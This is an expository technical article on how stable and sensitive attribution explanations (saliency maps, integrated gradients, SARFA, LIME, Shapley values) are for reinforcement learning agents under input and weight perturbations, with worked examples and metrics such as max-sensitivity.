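# Robustness of explanations for reinforcement learning agents under input and parameter perturbation

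## Explanations of reinforcement learning agents and what robustness asks of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions in an environment earn it more reward. In most current work, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and a person cannot tell why the agent did something by reading the network's weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these actions in a form people can use, such as a heat map over a video game screen that marks the regions on which the agent's last move depended.

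Such an explanation is robust if it stays much the same when a disturbance leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, and changes when the behavior does. For example, if altering a few pixels of the screen or shifting the weights slightly doesn't affect how the agent plays, the heat map should look much as it did before. Most of the theory behind these two expectations comes from work on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, and applying it to agents requires some care.

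### An agent that plays Pong

In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, here the last few frames of the screen, and picks an action $a_t$, such as moving its paddle up. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$, which is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action given a state.

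A good move in Pong often pays off only many steps later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The Q-value takes in the later rewards as well. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected sum of discounted rewards after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\;\big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\,\bigr]$$

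The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates these values with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The network has one output per action. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state. After training, the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value, $\pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a;\theta)$.

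Suppose an agent's scores in some state are 0.62 for "up", 0.60 for "stay" and 0.15 for "down". The agent moves up, and its action margin, the gap between the best score and the next best, is 0.02. A disturbance that shifts each score by less than 0.01, half the margin, cannot change the move, but a larger one may.

Some agents have no Q-values. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied actor-critic agents, in which one part of the network (the actor) gives a probability for each action and another (the critic) estimates the value $V(s)$ of the state. The network passed a greyscale 80 × 80 frame through four convolutional layers and a memory layer of 256 units, then produced one output for each action and one for the value. For such an agent, "the same behaviour" can mean the same most likely action or, more strictly, the same action probabilities.

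### What an explanation depends on

An explanation can be written as a function $e(s,a,\theta)$ of the state $s$, the action $a$ being explained and the network's weights $\theta$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) collects the mathematical definitions used across machine learning and writes $E(f,x)$ for a model $f$ and an input $x$. For an agent, $\theta$ replaces $f$, and $a$ is included because the network scores several actions.

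When $e$ returns one number per input feature, it is an attribution. When the features are pixels, researchers draw the attribution as a heat map called a saliency map. Other explanations identify the critical moments of a game, construct a counterfactual state in which the agent would have acted differently, or replace the agent with a simpler surrogate policy, such as a decision tree.

An attribution starts from some output of the network, and for agents the choice of output matters. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is in that state. When the Pong agent is about to lose a point, all its Q-values drop together. A saliency map computed from $Q(s,\text{up})$ alone will then highlight whatever makes the position bad, even if that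 did not affect the choice of "up" over "down".

### How the attribution methods work

The gradient is the simplest attribution. It assigns feature $i$ the value $\partial Q(s,a;\theta)/\partial s_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel brightens slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the linear example $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1,w_2)$, so it changes with the weights but not with the input. Neural networks are nonlinear, and their gradients also vary with the input. The gradient takes little compute and has a clear meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues note that a step along it tends to produce an input that doesn't look like a real frame. They found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor.

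Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path. The user picks a baseline state $\bar s$, often a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real state:

$$e_i=(s_i-\bar s_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial Q(\bar s+\alpha(s-\bar s),a;\theta)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

The pixel attributions from integrated gradients sum to $Q(s,a)-Q(\bar s,a)$, so the method divides a known total among the pixels. A pixel with the same value in the input $s$ and the baseline $\bar s$ gets zero attribution whatever the gradient, so with a black baseline, the black background of Pong always gets zero. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists integrated gradients among the methods available for agents.

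Perturbation methods need no gradient, because they alter part of the input, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Occlusion, for example, covers a patch of the input with a grey square. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the square removes information but also adds a colour and four edges, which might make an image classifier more likely to predict an elephant.

They therefore blurred the frame locally. Their disturbed frame is

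$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame, $M(i,j)$ is a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near the centre the blurred copy dominates; further out the original frame returns. If the ball sits at $(i,j)$, the blur smears it, and the network has less to go on about where the ball is. The saliency of that spot is half the squared distance between the actor's raw action scores before and after, $S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$, where $I'_{1:t}$ is the same history with only the latest frame blurred. A second map does the same for the critic's value. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score every five pixels, which comes to 256 altered frames for one map.

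Because $S_\pi$ adds up changes over all the actions, a region can score highly without being relevant to the action taken. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop to b6. The white queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move. Both the blur method's measure and an earlier one, the difference $Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s',\hat a)$ for the chosen move $\hat a$, therefore mark the queen as important. A black pawn on c6 is misleading in another way, because removing it makes a rival move better without changing the value of the chosen move.

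Their own method, SARFA, deals with the queen by turning the Q-values into relative scores, with $b$ running over all the actions:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves $P$ as it was, so a feature that merely makes the whole position better or worse gets a low $\Delta p$. For the pawn, SARFA compares the relative scores of the remaining actions before and after the disturbance. It measures their divergence $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and sets $K=1/(1+D_{KL})$. The saliency is the harmonic mean

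$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

which is low if either part is low. (The formula makes sense only where $\Delta p$ is positive, that is, where the disturbance makes the chosen action less attractive.) Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps and 57 per cent with no map; with maps from the two older methods they did worse than with none, at 41 and 25 per cent. Stockfish did not learn to play by reinforcement learning in these experiments, though SARFA needs only Q-values and works the same way on the Atari and Go agents that they also show.

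LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for classifiers in 2016, fits a linear model around one input. It generates many perturbed copies of the state, records the network's score for each, and fits the linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. They describe the network only in the region the copies cover, and the user chooses how wide that region is.

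Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the $n$ features are the players. Let $v(C)$ be the network's expected output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. Feature $i$ then gets the average of what it adds when it joins a set that lacks it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

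This is the only division that satisfies four fairness axioms (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Computing it exactly requires a sum over $2^n$ subsets, and an 80 × 80 frame has 6,400 pixels, so in practice researchers approximate the Shapley values, for example by training a second network to predict them directly.

Shapley explanations can also differ in which quantity they divide among the features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier uses of Shapley values on agents were incorrect or incomplete, and that explanations should cover the agent's performance as well as its individual outputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. A feature may matter to one of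 these and not to another, so two correct Shapley explanations of the same agent in the same state can differ.

### Two demands on an explanation

An explanation should be stable, meaning that it changes little when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If $s'$ is close to $s$ and the agent takes the same action $a$ in both, then $e(s',a,\theta)$ should be close to $e(s,a,\theta)$. The same applies to two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that produce the same actions. An explanation should also be sensitive to changes in behaviour. This is usually called parameter sensitivity when a change in the weights causes the change in behaviour.

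| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour stays the same** | Wanted: the explanation is stable | Fault: the explanation is unstable |
| **Behaviour changes** | Fault: the explanation is insensitive | Wanted: the explanation is sensitive |

An unstable map of the Pong agent might jump from the ball to the score display because of a few specks of noise, even though the paddle moves up in both cases. This would mislead people, who tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look the same, as Subhash and colleagues observe. An insensitive map changes too little. If someone replaces the network's weights with random ones, the paddle moves senselessly, but the map still traces the ball and the paddles because it reflects what is in the picture and almost nothing about the policy.

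Either demand is easy to satisfy alone. A procedure that returns the same heat map for every state and every network is perfectly stable, and one that returns random noise always changes. Subhash and colleagues note that, for classifiers, tightly limiting how fast an explanation may vary also suppresses variation where the prediction flips. They advise maximising robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

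Both demands appeared earlier in research on classifiers. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data. This had no effect on the model, but many saliency methods then gave misleading attributions. They argue that a reliable method should match the model's sensitivity to such transformations. For changes to the network, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) discusses implementation invariance, the requirement that two functionally equivalent networks get identical saliency maps. *Saliency Cards* (2022) treats input sensitivity and model sensitivity as independent attributes, so a user may reasonably trade some of one for more of the other.

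The table does not specify how large a change must be to count, or which states to compare when judging whether behaviour is "the same". Researchers address the first question with measures such as relative input stability, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. An experiment by Greydanus and colleagues shows why the choice of states matters. They added "hint pixels" encoding a strong expert player's move to the top of each Atari frame, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

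A good explanation should distinguish the two groups of agents, since only one had reason to rely on the hints. The groups behaved the same on the frames that the researchers watched, so giving them different explanations looks like a breach of stability. But an agent that relies on the hints would presumably play badly on frames without them. It is reasonable to require explanations to be stable under a change of weights when the two networks agree over a wide range of states, but when they agree only over a narrow range, this requirement can penalise the correct explanation.

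### Stability, faithfulness and the robustness of the policy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the policy relies on. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish faithfulness from an explanation's other virtues and to treat it as a matter of degree. Faithfulness is also distinct from stability. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues often won with a "kill shot", and while it lined up its paddle for one, the saliency map highlighted almost nothing but the paddle, not even the ball. If that map is right, an explanation that always highlighted the ball would be stable and look sensible to any human player, but it would be unfaithful. The chess study of Puri and colleagues has a similar limit. It measures whether the maps help people solve puzzles, but a map can do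 that by marking what matters in the position, whether or not the engine used it.

Subhash and colleagues note that where a network's scores change sharply from one state to the next, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too. Instability is a fault of the explanation method only to the extent that it exceeds the network's own.

A policy is robust if the agent's actions, or the rewards it collects, change little under perturbation. The saliency maps that explain a robust policy may still change erratically. It is arguably worse when a fragile policy has a stable saliency map, because nothing in the map shows that the action has changed.

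### Robustness as a criterion in surveys of the field

Qing and colleagues list three objective criteria for explanations of agents: decision performance (the rewards the agent collects), fidelity (their word for faithfulness), and robustness. They describe robustness as the "stability and reliability of the RL explanation" under changes and disturbances. They say researchers test it by perturbing the state or the model's parameters, generating the explanation again, and judging from the difference whether it has remained stable.

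None of the works the survey cites for these tests is about agents. For perturbed inputs, it cites a paper by Binder and colleagues on validating the predictions of neural networks and one by Nguyen and colleagues on time series classification. For perturbed parameters, it cites two papers by Adebayo and colleagues on image classifiers and an *Ecological Modelling* paper comparing ways to rank the variables in a neural network. The only entry marked for robustness in the survey's table of self-explainable agents is VIPER, a method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama for turning a neural policy into a decision tree. They proved that the tree's choice of action was robust, which is policy robustness. A 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues names fidelity and downstream performance as the quantitative measures and has no robustness criterion.

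The survey by Qing and colleagues also conflicts with a source it cites. It presents parameter tests as a check that the explanation remains stable, citing Adebayo and colleagues. But Adebayo and colleagues hold that a useful saliency method "ought to be sensitive to model parameters", and they test this by replacing trained weights with random ones, a procedure known as the parameter randomisation test. Subhash and colleagues, reviewing the same test, say that the explanations before and after randomisation should differ greatly, unlike in tests that perturb the input.

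The conflict disappears once the criterion accounts for whether the new weights change the agent's behaviour. Random weights destroy the policy, so an unchanged explanation is a fault (bottom row of the table). If a small adjustment leaves every action the same, the explanation should stay the same too (top row). A score for "robustness to parameter perturbation" can therefore be interpreted as good or bad only if it records whether the agent still acts the same way.

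## Why an explanation can change when the action does not

A greedy agent's action depends only on which score is highest. The Pong agent moves up whether the score for "up" leads by 0.02 or by 2. A gradient explanation depends on the slope of a score at the current state, and the slope can change a lot while the order of the scores stays the same.

### Slope and curvature

Write the action margin as $m(s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$, where $a$ is the chosen action and $b$ the runner-up. For a small disturbance $\delta$,

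$$m(s+\delta)-m(s)\approx\nabla m(s)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla m(s+\delta)-\nabla m(s)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, which measures its curvature. The margin moves by slope times step, and the gradient moves by curvature times step. A function can have a modest slope and a huge curvature, so a step that barely moves the margin can transform the gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the second approximation to explain why the saliency maps of image classifiers are unstable. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so this cannot happen.

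Suppose a state has two features and the margin is

$$m(s)=1+0.1\,s_1+0.01\sin(100\,s_2),\qquad \nabla m(s)=\bigl(0.1,\ \cos(100\,s_2)\bigr)$$

The sine term has an amplitude of only 0.01, but it oscillates so quickly that its slope reaches 1. The last column of the table gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

| State | Margin | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.10 | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
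| (1, 0.0157) | 1.11 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.01) |
| (1, 0.0314) | 1.10 | (0.1, −1) | (0.1, 0) |

In the first state, the gradient for feature 2 is ten times as large as the gradient for feature 1. After a step of 0.0157, feature 2 has almost no gradient and feature 1 ranks first. After another step of the same size, feature 2 ranks first again, but its gradient has the opposite sign. The agent takes the same action throughout, and its margin changes by at most 0.01.

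The approximation $H\delta$ predicts no change here if $H$ is computed at the starting point, because the second derivative in $s_2$, $-100\sin(100s_2)$, is zero there. The exact change is $\delta$ times the average of $H$ along the step. That average is about −64, and −64 × 0.0157 gives the drop of 1.

When an input has many dimensions, pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model $g(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curved function, and show that changing the input by $\delta$ changes the gradient by the proportion $(w\cdot\delta)\,g''/g'$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 80 for an 80 × 80 frame with equal weights and a weight vector of length 1. In this model, though, the gradient changes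 by the same proportion at every pixel, so a heat map rescaled to a fixed total would look the same. The ranking of pixels can change only when the network combines several curved functions that depend on different mixtures of pixels, as any deep network does.

In the simple model, the disturbance that most changes the gradient also most changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that this no longer holds for a two-layer network. They also measured the angle between the direction that most changes the gradient and the one that most changes the prediction for 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. A disturbance can therefore change a classifier's explanation a great deal while hardly changing its output.

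Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put the argument in geometric terms, again for classifiers. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. If the gradient turns as one moves along the surface, the surface must be curved. For a smooth network and a gradient $n$ rescaled to length 1, they prove that

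$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two points within the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line. In the sine example, the states with a margin of exactly 1.10 lie on the wavy curve $s_1=1-0.1\sin(100s_2)$. The first and third states in the table are 0.03 apart in a straight line but 0.20 apart along the curve, so the bound allows far more change than their closeness suggests. Search methods exploit this curvature to find the most damaging small disturbance. Conversely, the gradient changes only gradually where curvature is low, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates, which is why smoothing helps.

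Integrated gradients do better in the example for a reason that one can read off the formula:

$$e_1=s_1\int_0^1 0.1\,d\alpha=0.1\,s_1,\qquad e_2=s_2\int_0^1\cos(100\,\alpha s_2)\,d\alpha=0.01\sin(100\,s_2)$$

Differentiating the ripple multiplied its height by 100, and integrating the gradient divides it by 100 again. Feature 2's attribution therefore never exceeds 0.01 in size, and feature 1 ranks first wherever $s_1$ exceeds 0.1. The example favors integrated gradients because the margin is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Real networks mix their features, so they offer no such guarantee. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three explanation methods on image classifiers and found integrated gradients the hardest to disturb, but the attacks still succeeded.

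### Kinks, random samples and baselines

Many networks have no smooth curvature. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Within a piece the gradient is constant and $H$ is zero, but at a kink the gradient jumps. If part of a margin is $\max(0,\,s_1-0.5)$, moving $s_1$ from 0.499 to 0.501 raises the margin by only 0.001 but changes that part's gradient with respect to $s_1$ from 0 to 1.

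Dombrowski and colleagues treat a kink as a point of infinite curvature. They replace the ReLU with a smooth version, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, whose second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$, and their bound on the change in the explanation grows in proportion to $\beta$. The original ReLU is the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Their results are about classifiers, but game-playing agents also use ReLUs. The Atari agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) have them between all adjacent layers.

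LIME and most practical Shapley estimates can change even when the state doesn't, because they rely on random samples. A common way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in many random orders and average what each feature contributes when it is added. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02. Two features with true values of 0.05 and 0.04 would then be ranked wrongly about 36 per cent of the time, if their errors are independent and roughly normal. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the standard error. To avoid mistaking this noise for an effect of the perturbation, a researcher can explain the same state several times and see how much the results differ, or use the same random draws for the original and perturbed states.

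LIME has a further weakness on images. Huber and colleagues applied a version of it to Atari agents that uses a segmentation algorithm to group pixels into patches, then scores whole patches. They found that the results depended heavily on the choice of segmentation algorithm. A disturbance that shifts the border of a patch also changes the features being scored, regardless of how the policy responds.

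Explanations that compare the state with an altered one depend on the alteration. If integrated gradients is applied to the state (1, 0.0157) from the example with the baseline (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), feature 1 has the same value in the state and the baseline. Its attribution is therefore zero, and feature 2 ranks first with 0.01. Both explanations are correct. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients divides up the difference in output from a state where both features are zero, and with (1, 0), it divides up the difference from a state where only feature 2 has changed.

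The choice of alteration also matters in trained agents. Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps on four DQN agents by covering the whole frame, uncovering pixels in the order the map ranked them, and recording how quickly the agent's output recovered. Higher scores are better. On Pac-Man, maps made by occluding patches with black squares scored 3.08 for the Q-value when black covered the frame, against 0.53 for random maps. When random noise covered the frame, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 of random maps. Maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 when noise covered the frame, but only about as well as random maps when black did. The scores varied widely between states, and the test measures faithfulness, not stability. But the agent and the frames were the same for both colours, so changing the colour of the squares was enough to change which pixels ranked highest. Maps made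 by blurring also depended on the covering, scoring best of the perturbations with random noise but poorly with black.

### An offset shared by every Q-value

A gradient-based explanation of a Q-value can change when the agent's actions do not, because a greedy policy depends only on how the Q-values rank the actions in each state. Adding the same function of the state, say $5s_2$, to every action's Q-value leaves the ranking and the greedy policy unchanged, but it increases the gradient of every Q-value with respect to $s_2$ by 5.

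Suppose the agent chooses between "up" and "down", with $Q(s,\text{up})$ equal to the margin in the sine example and $Q(s,\text{down})=0$. At the state (1, 0.0157), the gradients are:

| Quantity explained | Before | After adding $5s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Q(s,\text{up})$ | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 5) |
| $Q(s,\text{down})$ | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Margin | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Softmax probability of "up" | (0.019, 0) | (0.019, 0) |

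Adding the same state-dependent offset to every action's Q-value can switch a saliency map of $Q(s,\text{up})$ from feature 1 to feature 2, although the agents with and without the offset would play every game identically. The offset cancels in the margin, which is the difference between two actions' Q-values. It also cancels in the softmax, which Puri and colleagues use in SARFA to turn Q-values into relative scores.

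Such offsets arise in practice. Programmers often speed up learning by adding a shaping reward for each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$. A well-known form is $F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. The discounted shaping rewards along a game add up to $-\Phi(s)$ for the first state, because each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s')$ of the next step. Every optimal Q-value in that state therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, whatever the action, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains. Choosing $\Phi(s)=-5s_2$ gives the offset in the table.

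The starting values of the Q-table can have the same effect. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its Q-values. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, so their tables always differ by their initial offset. They choose actions with the same probabilities under the greedy rule and the two most popular exploration rules. The proof covers Q-values stored in a table. In a neural network, each update also shifts the estimates for other states, so two such agents would probably diverge somewhat.

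Classifiers have a version of the same problem. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's raw scores (the scores before the softmax) can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability. They conclude that the gradient of a single raw score is meaningless on its own. Yet these gradients look orderly in ordinary networks. They suggest that this is because training also makes the scores capture something about how the images are distributed.

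*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that a classifier's explanations can change while its output probabilities stay the same. Lerma and Lucas altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding to every raw score ten times the summed activity at the top left corner of its last pooling layer. This left the probabilities unchanged. They then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to locate an object. In maps of the raw scores, the highlighted area moved to the top left corner, whether the object was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities didn't change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because it has no effect on the training loss. They tested only a handful of pictures, but the algebra is general. Their earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution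 Methods, What is Best?* (2023), also shows that gradients of raw scores and gradients of probabilities can lead to radically different conclusions.

As with a classifier, adding the same amount to every action score of an actor-critic agent that uses a softmax leaves its action probabilities unchanged. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues computes saliency from the actor's raw scores, so an equal shift in every score caused by blurring a region would add to that region's saliency without affecting any action probability.

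Q-values for different actions share a common part, the value of the state, which is meaningful, unlike the common part of a classifier's raw scores. A map of $Q(s,\text{up})$ that changes after reward shaping may therefore be correct about the expected reward but not about the choice of "up".

The common part can also be far larger than the differences between actions. In the Atari game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the best two actions. Their dueling network computes the two parts in separate streams, one for the state's value and one for each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the others. Their gradient map of the value stream for the racing game Enduro highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map of the advantage stream showed little when the road ahead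 was clear and highlighted a car directly in front.

A large common value also makes sampling noise worse. RISE, one of the methods Huber and colleagues tested, covers the frame with random masks. It scores each pixel by adding up the Q-values from the runs that left it visible and dividing by the expected number of such runs. With 1,000 masks that each keep a pixel with probability one half, the actual number of such runs varies by about 3 per cent. If the Q-value is around 15 in every run, this variation alone moves a pixel's score by about 0.47, more than ten times the action gap in Seaquest.

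Huber and colleagues' results also depended on which part of the Q-value they measured. On the game Frostbite with black covering, occlusion maps scored 5.65 for the Q-value and SARFA maps scored 1.53. For the advantage of the chosen action, SARFA maps scored higher, at 1.22 compared with 0.59 for occlusion maps. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the on-screen score as relevant, while maps from all the other methods regularly did.

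Explaining the margin or the softmax removes the offset. But the margin's gradient jumps whenever a different action becomes the runner-up, even if the chosen action stays the same. The softmax flattens out when one action is far ahead. With two actions, its gradient is $P(1-P)\nabla m$, and at a margin of 10 the factor $P(1-P)$ is about 0.00005, so the values in the map are tiny. Neither choice solves the problem of curvature, since the sine example already used the margin.

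### Whether the instability belongs to the policy

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise an objection to blaming the explanation. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and after a disturbance it correctly measures the sensitivity at the new input. They write that if the two maps differ, it is because the network itself is fragile.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that when a text classifier gives two similar sentences the same label but their attributions differ, the model may have processed them differently. The shared label is only weak evidence that it processed them the same way, because a two-class model that picked labels at random would still give both sentences the same label half the time. An agent choosing at random among Pong's three moves would repeat its move a third of the time. Agarwal, Johnson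 and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, slightly perturbed inputs to a small two-layer classifier while keeping the label the same. The network's internal representation of some of these inputs still moved close to that of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases.

How much this matters for an agent depends on its action margin. If the constant in the sine example is lowered from 1 to −0.095, all the gradients stay the same, but the margin at (1, 0) falls to 0.005. Moving $s_2$ to −0.0157 then brings the margin to −0.005, so the agent takes the other action, and feature 2 deserves its top rank in the gradient map. In the original example, no value of $s_2$ could move the margin outside the range from 1.09 to 1.11, so feature 2 was irrelevant to the choice. The gradient map is the same in both cases, so someone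 who sees only the map can't tell whether its instability matters for the action. Agents with gaps as small as those in Seaquest may well be in the small-margin case.

The objection fails where the policy is provably the same. If LIME produces two different explanations for one state, the difference can't come from the network. The objection also fails for the altered VGG19's classifications, which are provably unchanged. Lerma and Lucas contrast this network with a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heat map that highlights the watermark looks wrong but correctly shows what the classifier relies on, whereas the top left corner has no special influence on the altered network's output.

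For disturbed inputs, Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output or internal representation, instead of the change in the input. This only partly solves the problem, because the two versions can give very different results. In the sine example, the gradient changes by 1 between the first two states while the margin changes by 0.01, so the ratio for the output is 100 and the explanation looks very unstable. But suppose the network has an internal unit that computes $\sin(100s_2)$. That unit goes from 0 to 1, so the explanation changes by the same amount as the representation and the ratio is 1.

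Subhash and colleagues note that explanations can also change faster than the function they describe, so the instability does not always come from the network. If integrated gradients are stable where the plain gradient isn't, the network does not make every explanation unstable, but the steadier method is not necessarily more faithful. To find out whether feature 2 matters to the agent's choice, a researcher has to vary it over the range the agent encounters in play and check whether the action changes.

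## Measuring stability under small random changes to the state

The most direct way to test whether an explanation is stable is to add a little random noise to a state, check that the agent still takes the same action, and measure how much the explanation has changed. Researchers developed nearly all the measures for this test on classifiers. The measures differ in what they divide the change by, so two common ones can rank the same pair of explanation methods in opposite orders.

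### The procedure

For an agent, the test has five steps:

1. Record the trained agent playing, and draw states from the recording.
2. Make several copies of each state and add a small amount of random noise to each copy.
3. Run the policy on every copy, and discard the copies in which it picks a different action.
4. Explain the original action again in each remaining copy.
5. Compute how far each new explanation lies from the original one, and combine the results over copies and states.

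Agarwal and colleagues used 100 test inputs and 50 noisy copies of each in their experiments on classifiers. They also included randomly generated attributions as a control.

The states to perturb should come from the agent's own play because a network may behave erratically on inputs that never occur in play. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so a hundred frames from one game hold much less information than a hundred frames from different games.

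Gaussian noise suits continuous features such as position or speed, but not binary ones. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, two of the eight numbers in the state are 1 if a leg is touching the ground and 0 if it isn't. Adding noise can turn a 0 into 0.03, a value the game never produces.

The number of discarded copies depends on the action margin. If noise shifts the Pong agent's margin of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the agent changes its move in about 16 per cent of the copies. A researcher should report this share, because if only a fifth of the copies remain, the score covers only the noise that left the action unchanged. Some agents draw their moves at random from action probabilities and may move differently even in identical states, so for them the third step has to compare the probabilities.

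### Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz measure

Let $N(s)$ be the set of noisy copies of state $s$ that survive the third step, and write $e(s)$ for the explanation of the original action. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the largest change in the explanation:

$$\text{MS}(s)=\max_{s'\in N(s)}\lVert e(s')-e(s)\rVert$$

The local Lipschitz measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, divides each change by the size of the step that caused it:

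$$L(s)=\max_{s'\in N(s)}\frac{\lVert e(s')-e(s)\rVert}{\lVert s'-s\rVert}$$

Lower values of max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz measure both indicate a more stable explanation, but the two measures differ when an explanation jumps. For example, the gradient of $\max(0,\,s_1-0.5)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $s_1=0.5$, so max-sensitivity is 1 for any state with a perturbed copy on the other side of this kink. The local Lipschitz value also depends on how close the state is to the kink. It can reach almost 1,000 for a state 0.001 away and almost 10,000 for a state 0.0001 away, although the jump is the same size.

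Both measures take a maximum, so adding more copies can raise the score but never lower it. Two methods are comparable only if they are tested on the same number of copies, and preferably on the same copies. Subhash and colleagues note that a few isolated points can determine the maximum even when the explanation varies smoothly everywhere else. Bhatt and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by taking the average change, which random samples can estimate without bias.

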